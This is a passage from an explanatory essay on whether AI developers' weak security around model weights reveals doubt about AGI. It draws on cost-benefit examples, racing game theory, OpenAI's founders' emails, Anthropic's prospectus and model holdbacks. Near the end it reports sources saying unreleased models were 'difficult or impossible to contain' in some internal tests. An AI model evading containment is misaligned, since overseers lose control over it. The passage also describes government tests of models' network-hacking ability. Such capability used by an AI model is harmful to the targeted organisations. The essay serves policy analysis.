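The forecasts could also be wrong. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027. He warned that leaders who believed a contest for national survival would be over within a few years could "rationalize almost anything to win". In the Cold War, fear that one country after another would fall to communism had led the United States to support coups in Latin America and fight in Vietnam. He worried that officials would now nationalise AI companies, keep out foreign researchers or ban some large models, and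 so stifle the work that might make AI safe. If AGI was ten years further off, they would have had time to find better solutions.

Later progress has weakened most of his reasons for expecting a delay. He wrote that language models couldn't reason, and noted that the best scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. He also cited a survey of AI researchers who gave even odds that work like their own would be automated by 2060. Two years later, models were helping to prove famous conjectures and speeding up their developers' research.

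His warning about policy doesn't depend on those reasons, because even a good forecast can be wrong. A $10 billion measure that would prevent $100 billion of damage, but only if AGI arrives by 2028, is worth taking when the chance of that is above 10%. A lower chance or a higher cost can easily make it not worth taking.

Supporters of stricter security reply that waiting for certainty can also do harm. RAND argued in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, companies would need to start investing in security at once. Companies can begin with measures they won't regret if AGI comes late. A well-protected data centre would still keep criminals out if AGI took another ten years, whereas a country that drives away its foreign researchers may never get them back. Most of the steps that Kannegieter feared would be similarly hard to reverse.

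### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them. In July 2026 a public dispute over this practice began in the United States. A month earlier, the government had required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic had briefly withdrawn them worldwide. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th.

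*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

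Reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) linked the letter to Kimi's release. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI joined late, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), though OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told reporters the day before the letter appeared that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

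The signatories say that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall a model after its release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a wide community of researchers can find and fix problems that one company would miss. They also say that closed models aren't safe by default, because someone can break in or the models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure.

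Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open models would not address the dangers that worried him most, because the ban would probably not apply to terrorists and because the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its developers trained in secret and gave only to the army. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

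He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he thought, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted to settle such questions case by case, with tests before release. Each side's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But the two sides disagree less than their accusations imply. The signatories also want the law to deal with unlawful copying of closed models, and Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own best weights private. A developer can support open weights and still guard a frontier model closely, because it can test a model before publishing it, whereas a thief may take the model before those tests are done.

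The dispute also shows that securing the weights might preserve a lead only briefly. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and a company that sells access to its models is exposed to distillation however well it guards the weights. For an ordinary product, a few months' lead may not justify the cost of defending against a state. But if the model can automate AI research, its owner could build the next model in those months.

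## Whether weak security proves disbelief

Newport argued that a company expecting AGI would not build a video app. One could make a similar argument from revealed preference about weak security, that the developers can't really expect AGI because a company that did would protect it, and they don't protect their models well enough. Aschenbrenner came close to this argument in *Situational Awareness* when he wrote of the companies' plans to build AGI, "But they do not treat it as such." He accepted, though, that they believed in AGI, and he was criticizing their priorities.

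A rough calculation shows that a company can believe in AGI and still not find strong security worth the money, so weak security doesn't prove disbelief.

### What security is worth, and to whom

Suppose a company can pay to harden its systems against theft. The expected benefit is

chance that AGI-level weights exist × fall in the chance of theft × loss if someone steals them

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose hardening costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. Suppose also that theft would cost the company $100 billion and the world $2 trillion, including the company's loss.

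A company certain of AGI would gain 1 × 0.15 × $100 billion = $15 billion from hardening. That is less than hardening costs, so the company would decline if it cared only about its own losses. A company that thought AGI was a fantasy would also decline, so an outsider can't use the refusal to tell which belief a company holds.

Hardening is worth $300 billion to the world if AGI is certain and $30 billion if the chance of AGI is only 10%. Since it costs $20 billion, it breaks even when the chance is just under 7%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should therefore still want the company to harden its systems. Even if the developers' forecasts are exaggerated, the case for security holds unless the true chance is very low.

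Economists reach similar conclusions about other unlikely disasters. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which values a life at $10 million. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. He is writing about human extinction rather than theft, but his argument also applies to people who think the disaster is unlikely.

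### Why the company loses less than the world

The difference between the company's loss and the world's is an externality, a loss that falls on people other than those who cause it. In 2018 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that externalities may lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from a stolen model could easily be all three, since a spy agency would hide the theft and might not use the model for some time.

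The Council also estimated how much companies lose when an attack becomes public. It looked at 290 cyberattacks and data breaches at 186 companies between 2000 and early 2017, and compared each company's share price with the market over the following week. The companies lost about 0.8% of their value on average. In dollars, the average loss was $498 million but the median was $15 million, so a few very large losses account for most of the total.

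For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.8% would be $8 billion, far below the $100 billion in the example. But these figures include attacks that merely took a website offline, and none of the companies lost anything like AGI. The Council points out that a company whose intellectual property is stolen no longer has a monopoly on it. If a foreign rival used stolen weights to sell the same service for less, the owner's business might collapse. On the other hand, a company may never discover the theft, in which case investors couldn't react to it.

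### When the calculation comes out differently

Both conclusions depend on the inputs. The table changes one input at a time and shows how likely AGI must be before hardening pays.

| Change to the example | Pays for the company above | Pays for the world above |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 7% |
| Theft destroys a company worth $1 trillion | 13% | 7% |
| Hardening costs $1 billion | 7% | 0.3% |
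| Hardening cuts the chance of theft only to 15% | Never | 20% |
| Theft costs the world $200 billion | Never | 67% |
| A thief could also steal from two equally advanced rivals | Never | 10% |

(The last row assumes that each rival has its own independent 20% chance of theft and that one theft does all the damage.)

If theft would destroy a company, its refusal to harden its security is evidence that it doesn't believe AGI is near. A company that put the chance of AGI at 50% would expect to save $75 billion by spending $20 billion on security, so a purely selfish company should pay. Refusing cheap measures is also evidence of disbelief. A company that refuses an equally effective measure that costs $1 billion either thinks AGI is unlikely or has some reason that the calculation leaves out.

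The case for strengthening security without being confident that AGI is near can also fail. If the security measures barely work, or if a stolen model would do only moderate damage, the world should pay for them only when AGI is fairly likely.

The example also assumes that the company doesn't care about anyone else, but the developers don't describe themselves that way. Anthropic says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models to the world exceed their costs. Suppose a company certain of AGI counts each dollar other people lose as a fraction *w* of a dollar it loses itself. Hardening is then worthwhile if 0.15 × (100 + 1,900*w*) is more than 20, which requires *w* to be above about 2%. At a 10% chance of AGI, *w* would have to be above 65%.

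So if a company says it is confident of AGI and cares about the world, its refusal to harden its security needs explaining. It may doubt the forecast or care less about other people than it says. But the calculation also treats hardening as only a financial expense and leaves out what competitors do while the company hardens its security.

### A race between believers

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of pressure. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so every precaution slows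 a team down.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same level of safety, *s*, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*μ*. But the team wins one time in *n*, and its AI is then more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Each team gains by cutting safety until the two effects are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

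Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

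More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI riskier. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *μ* = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

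Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams that know everyone's capability can see when a race is close. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2, because a higher level would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability as when they know their own or everyone's. When enmity and *μ* are both low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

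Every team in this model is certain that the winner will build a very powerful AI and knows exactly how its choices affect the chance of disaster, yet the teams still cut back on safety. A team that thought such an AI was impossible would have no reason to take that risk, so believing in AGI can even cause poor precautions.

### What the racing model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues modelled accidents in an AI race and left out theft. Security slows a company down, as precautions do in their model, but they assume that only the winner's safety matters, whereas a thief can steal an AI system from a losing team. Theft could also change who wins. They acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same level of enmity and settling the race in a single step.

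Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. A parameter *m* sets how much a lead counts. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. Cutting corners therefore improves a team's chances far more when *m* is high, and races in which small leads are decisive are usually more dangerous. Luck also changes the result about information. The race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless small leads are decisive.

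They also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster, which is closer to the problem of theft. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good that each team would like the other to provide.

Real companies can also see a rival slow down and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm counts only its own lost profits, and the result depends on how great the danger is:

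- If it is low, the firms race, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If it is high, the firms can keep to a safe pace, and racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer each firm's best response to a rival that does the same.
- In between, both racing and restraint can last, depending on how each firm expects the other to respond.

In the middle case, two firms with the same beliefs about AI might race or hold back, so an outsider couldn't infer their beliefs from their actions.

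Fudenberg and Koh also find that hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because competitors use information about each other's progress differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' single-step race, a team uses it to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's longer contest, a firm uses it to notice that a rival has broken an understanding and respond before the rival gets far ahead. The longer contest describes AI companies better, because they have been watching and reacting to one another for years.

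Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the pressure to race. In his main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would extend this to 69 months, even without counting losses to anyone else. So even entirely selfish companies would want to go much more slowly if they could act together. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if all three followed the rule.

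Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of real companies. He then set the strength of competition so that the companies in his model would choose to race that fast. The model shows how competition could produce such a race, but it doesn't measure how much pressure OpenAI or Anthropic feels.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The study concludes that safety failures may occur even when people don't underestimate the risk. However, how people play a game is weak evidence of how executives act, because executives have much more to lose and have to persuade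 colleagues.

### Other reasons a believer might not act

A company might believe in AGI and still have weak security for reasons other than competition. Organizations can fail to protect things they clearly value. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone, yet China stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure companies working on the project.

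A company can also believe AGI is near and still have weak security because strong security takes years to build. Ladish concluded from RAND's work that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. A company that became convinced in early 2025 that AGI was near, and started work at once, could therefore still lack SL5 in December 2026. Its current security would reflect how late it started, so an outsider would learn more about its beliefs from the work it had under way.

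A company might also think, as Aschenbrenner did of GPT-4, that its current models aren't worth a huge effort to protect. If it expects AGI in 2029, it almost certainly won't have AGI-level weights to protect in 2026, so having stronger security this year would bring almost no benefit. That excuses weak protection for today's weights, but the company would still need to start now on any defenses that take three years to build.

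Staff may also resist tighter security. Physicists in 1939 and 1940 were used to publishing, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Bohr doubted that anyone could produce nuclear energy, so Enrico Fermi is a better example of a believer who opposed secrecy. He called it absurd even after his graphite measurements. Aschenbrenner's proposed measures would require much more of AI researchers, including regular integrity tests. An executive who believes in AGI might delay these measures for fear of losing the people needed to build it. But staff resistance can't explain every case, since some of the insiders who spoke to the Harris brothers said that researchers had asked for better security and executives had refused.

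Even when the chief executive is convinced, other managers may not be. Anthropic admits in its scaling policy that work on reducing risk is hard to prioritise, because it requires several departments to cooperate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and can conflict with short-term business needs. It publishes its safety goals partly to make such work harder to put off. If security measures needed the consent of four departments, and each independently agreed to 70% of proposals, only about 24% would get through (0.7⁴).

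Finally, people who expect AGI can still be too optimistic about how likely theft is or how much it would matter. Some argue that American companies would stay ahead even if their secrets leaked, because they would move faster. Aschenbrenner replied that China might build more computing power, and that a lead of a month or two would leave no time to make the technology safe. Others may underestimate how likely spies are to succeed. Suppose executives think hardening would cut the chance of theft from 4% to 1%. Even if theft would destroy their $1 trillion company, hardening would be worth at most $30 billion to them. They would pay $20 billion for it only if they put the chance of AGI above two-thirds, so an executive who thought AGI more likely than not could still turn it down.

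## What words, private records and costly acts reveal

An outsider can't infer from weak security whether a developer believes AGI is near, because believers and disbelievers can both have it. Better evidence would be something disbelievers rarely produce. Talking about AGI on a stage in Davos is free and may attract investors. A private email is harder to explain as advertising, a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, and a company that holds back a finished product loses money. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone without the belief it suggests.

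It also matters whose belief the evidence concerns, because founders, current executives, staff and investors know different things and have different reasons to exaggerate. An engineer's fear is good evidence of fear among engineers but weaker evidence of what the chief executive thinks.

### The founders' emails

The best private records come from OpenAI. Elon Musk helped to found it, left in 2018 and later sued it and Altman. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published more in 2024 to support its side. A compilation of both sets, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

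OpenAI didn't exist yet, so Altman had no customers to impress. But his private message may still have been a sales pitch, because he was writing to Elon Musk, who was very rich, had already called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and would become OpenAI's main early donor.

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who became its chief scientist, wrote that as the company got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Elon Musk replied, "Yup." The founders were already privately planning for more secrecy as AGI approached. Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruitment, which supports the critics' suspicion that OpenAI chose some of its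 public ideals because they were useful.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing what AGI would cost. In a 12 July email to Musk, which OpenAI later released, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that they had reason to believe "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He gave no date for AGI. His estimate now looks far too low, but it suggests that he took AGI seriously as an engineering project.

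The most revealing email came two months later, on 20 September, during a dispute about who would control a planned for-profit company. Writing to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, Sutskever called the negotiation "the highest stakes conversation that Greg and I have ever participated in" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

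Musk replied to this email the same day, saying that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. People who thought AGI was a fantasy would have had less reason to offend their biggest donor over who would control it. But they might still have done it to keep control of a promising company. In a private journal from that autumn, which the lawsuit also made public, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, though he could have wanted the money and also believed in AGI.

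Both sides in the lawsuit chose emails that helped their case, so the published set may give a distorted picture. One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* on the forum LessWrong saw no sign of careful discussion of the ethics and thought the founders were improvising. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015, and that the founders had discussed the subject at length elsewhere.

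The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders believed between 2015 and 2017 that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts made in 2026, because they give no near date for AGI and Musk and Sutskever have since left OpenAI.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the American public. Buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a materially false statement, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't false merely because events prove it wrong, though it can be false if the company never held it. An insincere "we believe" is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in a speech at Davos. The difference is limited in practice, because courts often dismiss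 vague optimism as sales talk and an executive's private beliefs are hard to prove.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that it believes abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet. The statement clearly expresses a belief in transformative AI, but it gives no year, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to the dates in its roadmap or in Amodei's interviews.

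Anthropic was more guarded about danger. It wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It gave no estimate of its own, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

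Anthropic's warnings were milder in the document written for investors than its chief executive's are elsewhere. This is some evidence that the warnings aren't mainly a way to excite investors, because if they were, you would expect the strongest ones in that document. But cautious lawyers would probably have softened the language in any case.

The length of the warnings is poor evidence of belief. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk but almost never for including a far-fetched one, so its lawyers include both. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words in its own filing.

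Anthropic's descriptions of its current operations are harder to fake, because opponents in a lawsuit could check them against internal records. The company wrote that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Carpenter (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, also quotes its warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Mowshowitz concluded that the core business plan was for AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The company gave investors roughly the same account of automated research as it gives in its safety documents. That account would also appeal to investors, since a company whose product improves itself could grow very quickly.

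In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asked how the lawyers would describe a risk to civilisation. Investors paid $81 billion for the shares in November, but that is little evidence of whether they believed the warnings. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that the shares are otherwise worth $100. Money would be no use to her if she were dead, so she may ignore the 10% and pay the full $100, the same as an investor who thinks the chance is zero.

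### A contract that depended on AGI

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement in which some rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The panel's decision affected three things:

- **Revenue:** OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- **Research methods:** Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
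- **Cloud services:** Microsoft's Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for outside access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves ran until 2032, including any models built after AGI.

Two large companies are unlikely to have negotiated these terms if both were sure that AGI was decades away. But a clause can be worth having even if the event it covers is unlikely. If early verification would cost Microsoft $40 billion and Microsoft put the chance of it at 5%, the company should have been willing to give up as much as $2 billion for better terms.

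Microsoft may also have wanted the panel because it distrusted OpenAI, which stood to gain from an early declaration that would end its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft would want an independent check just as much if it feared a false declaration as if it thought AGI was coming. Because a declaration would end the payments, OpenAI's executives could also improve their bargaining position by saying AGI was close.

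The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology can do. If OpenAI had been certain of AGI by 2028, it would have been giving up a valuable chance to stop paying early. But in return it got the cap and the freedom to sell its products through other clouds. Outsiders don't know how much each side valued these concessions, so they can't work out from the deal what either believed about AGI.

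### Why Amodei doesn't buy more computing power

Developers' spending on computing power should be better evidence of what they believe, because executives who are wrong could ruin their companies. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he didn't buy far more computing power if he expected so much progress so soon.

Amodei was about 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data centre" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would arrive within one to three. But he was much less sure how soon powerful AI would bring in revenue, and a company has to order data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing roughly tenfold a year. If he bought enough computing power for that growth to continue and it came a year late, or was only fivefold, the company could go bankrupt.

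A chief executive who thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive on time could still reasonably limit spending on computing power. In an invented example, a company can buy either $200 billion or $1 trillion of it. If AGI arrives on time, the smaller purchase brings in $500 billion and the larger one $2.5 trillion. If AGI is late, either brings in $250 billion. At a 60% chance that AGI is on time, the larger purchase makes an average profit of 0.6 × $1,500 billion − 0.4 × $750 billion = $600 billion, and the smaller one makes $200 billion. But the larger purchase also has a 40% chance of losing $750 billion, which would destroy the company.

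Amodei's explanation therefore makes sense, but it also suggests that he is unsure of the year, the revenue or both. Someone 99% sure of both would probably buy much more. His restraint fits the odds he gave Patel better than it fits the confident tone of some of his other forecasts. The commercial explanation is that any sensible business avoids debts it may not be able to pay, whatever it thinks of AGI.

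Since then Anthropic has committed far more. Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) listed $900.9 billion in November. Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had underestimated its needs in the past, a risk Amodei had accepted by being cautious.

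According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The November figure is more than 13 times that. But revenue had risen 45% in three months, and two more years at that pace would bring it to about $1.3 trillion a year. Executives who expected this growth to continue could have signed the same contracts without any view about AGI. Still, a company would struggle to earn $1.3 trillion a year from AI that didn't transform much of the economy. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic's executives expect very large economic effects soon, and weaker evidence that they expect AI that can do nearly everything people can.

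### What share sales show about staff

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A critic could take the sale as evidence that the sellers doubted AGI was near. If AGI was two years away and OpenAI was likely to build it, $500 billion was a very low price, and people with inside knowledge should have kept their shares.

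These employees may have sold shares that they expected to rise. Most had nearly all their wealth in one private company and few chances to sell. They might have wanted a house, or money that would still be there if OpenAI failed. Suppose an employee thinks her shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or become worthless, which makes them worth five times today's price on average. If she cares equally about each doubling of her wealth, she should still keep only 44% of it in the shares and sell the rest (using the Kelly criterion, the standard formula for such bets, 0.5 − 0.5/9).

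OpenAI had reportedly authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and employees as a group sold about two-thirds of that. They might have kept the rest because they were confident in the company, because of taxes, or because they hoped to sell at a higher price later. Someone who expected AGI to kill everyone might also have sold early to enjoy the money. An outsider can therefore infer very little about employees' beliefs from their share sales, and even less about Altman's.

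Existing shareholders also sold some shares in Anthropic's public offering, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's seven founders kept control through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. People who expected AGI would care a great deal about controlling the company that built it, but so would the founders of almost any very valuable company, and many technology founders have made similar arrangements.

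The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the prospectus describes the pledge as revocable, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business site. A binding pledge would have been strong evidence that money wasn't their main motive. But founders who gave away their equity could still privately doubt that AGI is near, or believe it and be wrong.

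### Holding back a model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic gave up sales of the model to most of its customers while its rivals went on releasing models.

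The restriction could have served Anthropic's interests in several ways:

- Calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. OpenAI got a great deal of attention in 2019 by holding back its full GPT-2 model, which would seem harmless today.
- Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power.
- A small group of known users makes it harder for competitors to collect answers for distillation.
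- A company might be sued, or lose its customers' trust, if criminals used its product in a major attack.

The danger did have a real basis, however. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. The restriction was also short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months of lost sales is a real cost, but a company could accept it for its reputation alone.

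The episode is also better evidence of what developers believe about hacking than of what they believe about AGI. An executive could think that Mythos would help criminals break into banks and that AGI was still 30 years away.

Anthropic's later decision to delay training bears more directly on security. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved the start from November to January, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights". Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model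 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the delay was not a response to a particular incident.

Running six weeks behind schedule could cost Anthropic roughly $2.6 billion a quarter. This estimate assumes that revenue grows 45% a quarter and depends entirely on when new models arrive, so a company six weeks late earns about 16% less at any given time. The true cost is probably lower, because customers also buy existing models and Anthropic may catch up.

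Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay. A six-week wait sets it back less if the chips it needs are late anyway, and outsiders can't tell when training would otherwise have begun. Amodei also used the announcement to argue for laws that would slow every developer. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as an attempt to nudge competitors, and wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stand by while they overtook it. If rivals or Congress followed, Anthropic would recover much of what it had lost.

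EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had also told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. This may be the same delay. Inventing it would have exposed the company to lawsuits, so the delay is less likely to have been purely for show and is better evidence than a speech. It suggests that Anthropic's executives thought their next weights would be worth much more protection than the company had in place, but it doesn't show that six weeks was enough time to add that protection.

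The comparable evidence for OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI told Axios in November that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but the company gives up nothing until those requirements actually delay one. Anthropic also publishes more about its decisions than most of its rivals do, so those rivals may have made sacrifices that outsiders haven't heard about.

### People who left and people who stayed

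Employees who resign can lose unvested shares, a very high salary and a part in work they may regard as historic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI, and wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding that this "is not a marketing stunt."

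Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound more moderate in the press than in private. If so, they understate at least their concerns about danger in public, whereas the marketing view holds that they exaggerate them. Coxon had worked with these people and had nothing obvious to gain by defending the sincerity of companies that the same post called irresponsible. But this is one person's account of what others said, with no names or records that an outsider could check.

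Coxon left two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. How much that cost Coxon depends on how many shares Coxon had already earned, which isn't public. Resigning is a much smaller sacrifice for a researcher who is already rich, and it can also bring public attention or a new job.

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clearer case. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result, most of his family's wealth, *The New York Times* reported that June. OpenAI later let departing employees keep their shares, but he didn't know it would. A commercial motive is very hard to find, since being known as a critic was unlikely to earn him as much as he risked.

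People who resign over safety are unusually worried, so they are a poor guide to the average employee. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on some employees who may have stayed, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, but had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

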